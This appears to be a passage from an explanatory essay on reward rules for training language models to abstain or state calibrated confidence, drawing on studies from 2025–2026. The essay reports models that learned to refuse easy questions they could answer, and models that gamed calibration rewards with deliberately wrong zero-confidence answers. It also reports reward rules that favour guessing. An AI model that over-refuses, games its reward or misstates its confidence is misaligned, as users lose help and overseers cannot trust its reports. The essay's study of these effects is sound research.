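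The calculation assumes that caught errors do no harm. If each one wastes a tenth of the value of a correct answer, the legible model's 26 extra caught errors raise the break-even point from 3.3 to about 3.8. It also assumes that the overseer never rejects a correct answer. Suppose the overseer finds the answer-only model's reasoning confusing and rejects a quarter of its correct answers, but only 5% of the legible model's. That leaves 60 usable answers from the answer-only model and 57 from the legible one. If caught errors again do no harm, the legible model is better whenever an undetected error does more than half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

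A translator like Kim and Lee's could reduce the number of errors that get through without lowering accuracy. If accuracy stayed at 80% and the overseer caught 80% of the 20 errors, only 4 would get through. But if the translations made wrong answers more persuasive and the overseer caught only 20% of the errors, 16 would get through instead of 14.

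## Reward rules between the two extremes

A correct hunch gets the full reward under an answer-only rule and none under a strict derivation rule. Some rules between these extremes make the reward depend on how likely the hunch was to be right. Others reward the conclusion and the derivation separately, or delay the reward until someone settles the question.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has no derivation, only a hunch with a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, stating the hunch earns 0.3 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Even a hunch with a 1% chance is worth stating. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that under such a rule, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

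They mainly criticize the public tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The same arithmetic applies to a training reward, and *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a 1-or-0 reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering then earns on average

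p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) The 30% hunch is worth stating only if the penalty is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Paying c/(1 + c) for an abstention, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive.

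The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which varies from one use to another. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that tests state the scoring rule in the question. They tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. When they stated rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

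### Models that stop answering

The threshold c/(1 + c) describes what a rational agent would do. Training only adjusts probabilities in small steps, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the resulting behavior can be very different. They trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first token committed it to answering or refusing.

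Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. It could still answer them correctly, getting 94% to 97% right when forced to respond. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalties on hard questions had evidently trained it to refuse questions in general.

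Such a model has trouble recovering, because one that answers once in 1,000 attempts hardly ever receives the reward for answering. Developers often add a second penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Che and colleagues prove that the effect of this penalty weakens by the same factor. A larger Qwen model did recover, after hardly answering for roughly 6,000 steps.

DeepSeek's method of rescaling scores can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts abstain and the other gives a wrong answer, with a penalty of 9 points. After rescaling, the wrong answer scores −3.87, the same as it would with a penalty of 1. A right answer in its place would score +3.87. Once answers have become rare, a penalty meant to set the threshold at 90% therefore sets it at 50%.

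Other experiments have had mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training two small models on medical multiple-choice questions with various rewards for "I don't know". IBM's Granite never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. With the same 0.3 reward, a Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed scale of 1, 0 and −1 can also lead to total abstention, after which every attempt gets the same score and learning stops. *TruthRL* used the same scale without causing total abstention. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

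*TIAR* (2026) proposes basing the reward for abstaining on the model's estimated success rate on the question. An abstention earns 1 if all the model's attempts to answer fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This leaves the threshold for answering at 50% but increases the difference in reward between answering and abstaining on questions far from it.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives full marks for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could get a perfect score by abstaining on every question. In practice, with a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model kept its accuracy and abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. So what a model learns depends on the mixture of questions and the model's initial behavior as well as the reward formula.

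### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can avoid the choice between answering and abstaining by asking for an answer together with a probability q that it is right. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives the best average score for the honest probability. The Brier score, which Turtel and colleagues used for forecasts, is one example. The loss is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the 30% hunch, the average loss depends on what the model reports:

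Reporting 0.3: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Reporting 0.9: 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57

In general the average loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second part disappears only when the model is honest.

When this rule is the only reward, however, a model can reduce its loss to zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with only this reward, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

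Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by adding the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

y − (q − y)²

An honest model now earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The 30% hunch earns 0.09 if the model reports 30%, and loses 0.27 if it reports 90%. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0 at best, so the model should give its most likely answer and an honest probability. The rule rewards conclusions that come without a derivation, and rewards more reliable ones more.

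The two parts of the reward must be balanced. If the Brier loss counts double, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The 30% hunch loses 0.12, so the model does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues found models doing this. On the hardest questions in one reading test, accuracy was 21.0% with answer-only reward, 20.3% with Damani's rule and 9.6% with the doubled loss. Some models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. The doubled loss did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

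Tan and colleagues also prove that such rules are closely related to penalties for errors. Suppose the model states q and a threshold t is then drawn at random. If t is below q, the model's answer counts, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. If t is above q, the model is treated as having abstained. By stating q, the model in effect decides whether to answer at every possible penalty. If t is drawn with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones, the average score is exactly Damani's reward. For example, a correct answer at 30% confidence earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, because 51% of the draws fall below 0.3.

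Damani and colleagues tested their rule on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right. The error was 0.37 with answer-only reward and 0.03 with their rule, while accuracy barely differed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Prompting the answer-only model to think about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34. On mathematics, their rule reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%.

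A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose which answers to trust. A better test is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the reading questions, this rate was 69% with the new reward and 50%, the same as chance, with the answer-only reward. On mathematics, it was 67% with the new reward, while a separate model trained to judge the answer-only model's solutions reached 78%.

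### The cost on hard problems

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Damani's rule lowered accuracy on harder mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with answer-only reward and with Damani's rule. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 40.0% with answer-only reward and 32.8% with Damani's rule. On MATH-500, an easier test, Damani's rule did slightly better.

Ma and colleagues prove that the two aims conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence. The shape of p² may contribute, because a model gains very little reward by improving on problems it hardly ever solves. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 2%, its average reward rises by 0.01 under answer-only reward but by only 0.0003 under Damani's rule. Che and colleagues noticed this and recommend giving correctness more weight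 than confidence. Doubling the weight on correctness makes the average reward p + p², which rises steadily from the start.

They tried this version on the mixture of questions that had made their small model stop answering. The model had to answer every question, and a simple probe read its confidence from its internal activity. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which confidence passed the threshold for showing an answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They advise applying such a threshold only when people use the model, never during training.

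Ma and colleagues instead give the answer-only reward to the reasoning and answer tokens, and separately reward the confidence tokens for how closely the stated confidence matches the model's own success rate. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 41.6%, with a calibration error of 0.19 instead of 0.52. The differences in accuracy on that test amount to only two or three problems. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy was 57.4% with answer-only reward, 56.5% with Damani's rule and 60.8% with separate rewards.

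*SanSi* (2026) uses a simpler formula, y − q, for a model that picks from a list of options. This works because q is also the probability that the model picks that option. A model that could write any number for q would always write 0.

### Splitting the credit

None of these rules pays for a derivation. Jaffe and Quinn's remedy for mathematics suggests a rule with two payments:

s × y + (1 − s) × v

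Here v is 1 if there is a valid derivation and 0 if there isn't, and s is the share of the reward for the conclusion. A model with no derivation can earn s by labelling its conclusion as a conjecture. That model or another can earn the rest by supplying the derivation. A conclusion with a bogus proof should earn less than the same conclusion with an honest label, or the model has no reason to use the label. Shao and colleagues similarly gave 0.24 for accurately describing a worthless proof's faults, though this rewarded candour rather than a correct conclusion.

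The obvious danger is that the model stops at the conjecture. Suppose an attempt at a derivation succeeds 20% of the time, and the developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for the extra text. If s is 0.7, continuing adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the model does better to stop. If s is 0.3, continuing adds 0.14, so the model does better to continue. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a similar control, in which a fixed reward for giving up partway through a problem determines how often the model gives up. Granite's total abstention shows that a small, certain reward can lead a model to stop attempting answers, although a conjecture is less safe than "I don't know" because it has to be right.

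The share matters even when extra text is free, because training compares each attempt with the others. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts reach the right answer with a valid derivation, 8 state it as a conjecture and 4 are wrong. These are the rescaled scores:

| Attempt | s = 0.3 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a derivation | +1.63 | +1.09 |
| Right, labelled as a conjecture | −0.27 | +0.27 |
| Wrong | −1.09 | −1.63 |

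With the smaller share, training makes bare conjectures less common on this question. If no attempt had a derivation and 12 were right and 4 wrong, the correct conjectures would score +0.58 for any share above zero. A small share therefore reinforces correct conjectures when the model can't produce a derivation but discourages them when it can. This is a reason to make s small but not zero.

It doesn't help a model that almost never finds a derivation. If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. A second model, trained to prove the first one's conjectures, could supply more derivations, much as Kim and Lee's translator rewrites a solver's answers. But the first model's training would then not favor conclusions that anyone can derive.

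### Paying when the question is settled

Delayed credit extends the approach that Turtel and colleagues used for forecasts. The developer gives no reward at first, then applies Damani's formula once the correct answer is known. In mathematics, that would happen when someone found a proof or a counterexample. This rule would have rewarded Ramanujan for most of the results in his notebooks and penalized him for his claims about primes.

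The wait can last decades. It took 39 years to disprove Pólya's conjecture and 88 to disprove Mertens's, while developers replace their models within months. A developer could use an old claim to train a newer model, but the newer model might never have produced that claim. Training on another model's text can also harm the model being trained. When Ma and colleagues trained their model on text it had not just produced, its average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%.

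A second problem is that the claims settled first aren't a fair sample. If 80 of 100 conjectures are true, mathematicians might prove 8 of the true ones within a year and refute 10 of the 20 false ones, since a counterexample is often easier to find than a proof. Only 8 of the 18 settled conjectures, or 44%, would then be true. A model trained on these would learn to report 44% confidence in conjectures that are true 80% of the time. If training doesn't penalise unsettled claims, it also favours errors that come to light only after it ends.

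Both problems are smaller for questions that will be settled on a date known in advance, such as who will win an election. A developer could give delayed credit only for such questions and count every claim the AI makes about them.

### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to a competition problem with a known answer, a forecast of next year's election, and advice on a policy whose effects nobody can ever isolate. As before, y is 1 for a right answer, v is 1 for a valid derivation, and p is the chance that the answer is right.

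| Rule | Competition problem (checkable now) | Election forecast (checkable later) | Policy advice (never checkable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only: y | Any guess is worth making | The same, a year later | No score |
| Derivation only: v | A right hunch earns nothing | Sound steps earn credit now, whatever happens | Steps earn credit as far as a checker can follow them |
| Penalty: y − c(1 − y) | A hunch is worth stating if p is above c/(1 + c) | The same, a year later | No score |
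| Stated confidence: y − (q − y)² | An honest hunch earns p² on average | The same, a year later | No score |
| Split credit: sy + (1 − s)v | A right conjecture earns s, and a derivation the rest | The derivation's share comes now, the conclusion's in a year | Only the derivation's share |
| Delayed credit: the confidence score, on settlement | No need to wait | An honest hunch earns p² on average, in a year | Never pays |

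### Without a known answer

The last column is nearly empty because every rule except the derivation reward needs y. A developer could replace y with a judge's opinion, but that favours the answers the judge prefers and distorts the model's stated confidence. If a model is 95% sure of a claim that the judge would accept only 20% of the time, it would score best by reporting 20%. Che and colleagues limit their conclusions to grading by a program, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can distort a model's confidence.

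One option is to train the model's confidence on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to questions without them. Damani's model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on six other tests, which was still much better than the answer-only model's 0.46. But all six tests had known answers, and nobody can measure the error on questions that have none.

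A developer can also check whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 1, so the developer could subtract the square of any discrepancy from the reward without knowing which is true. Damani and colleagues found that their model's confidence in rival answers often added up to more than 1 on unfamiliar kinds of question. But a model that gives 90% to a false claim and 10% to its opposite would incur no penalty, because those probabilities add up to 1.

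Parts of an uncheckable answer may be checkable. Advice about a pension reform might rest on a sum that a program can verify and a prediction about next year's retirements. The developer could reward the sum and the prediction if they are correct, and leave the overall recommendation out of the score. If the developer instead gave the recommendation a 0 while other attempts scored higher, the model would learn to stop making recommendations.

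Much of the advice for checkable questions comes from published work. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in tests, Che and colleagues recommend scoring confidence and giving more weight to correctness, and Ma and colleagues recommend rewarding the answer and the confidence separately. The small share for conjectures, the fixed settlement dates and the suggestions for questions without a known answer are inferences from the arithmetic and from Jaffe and Quinn's proposal. None of these experiments tested them.
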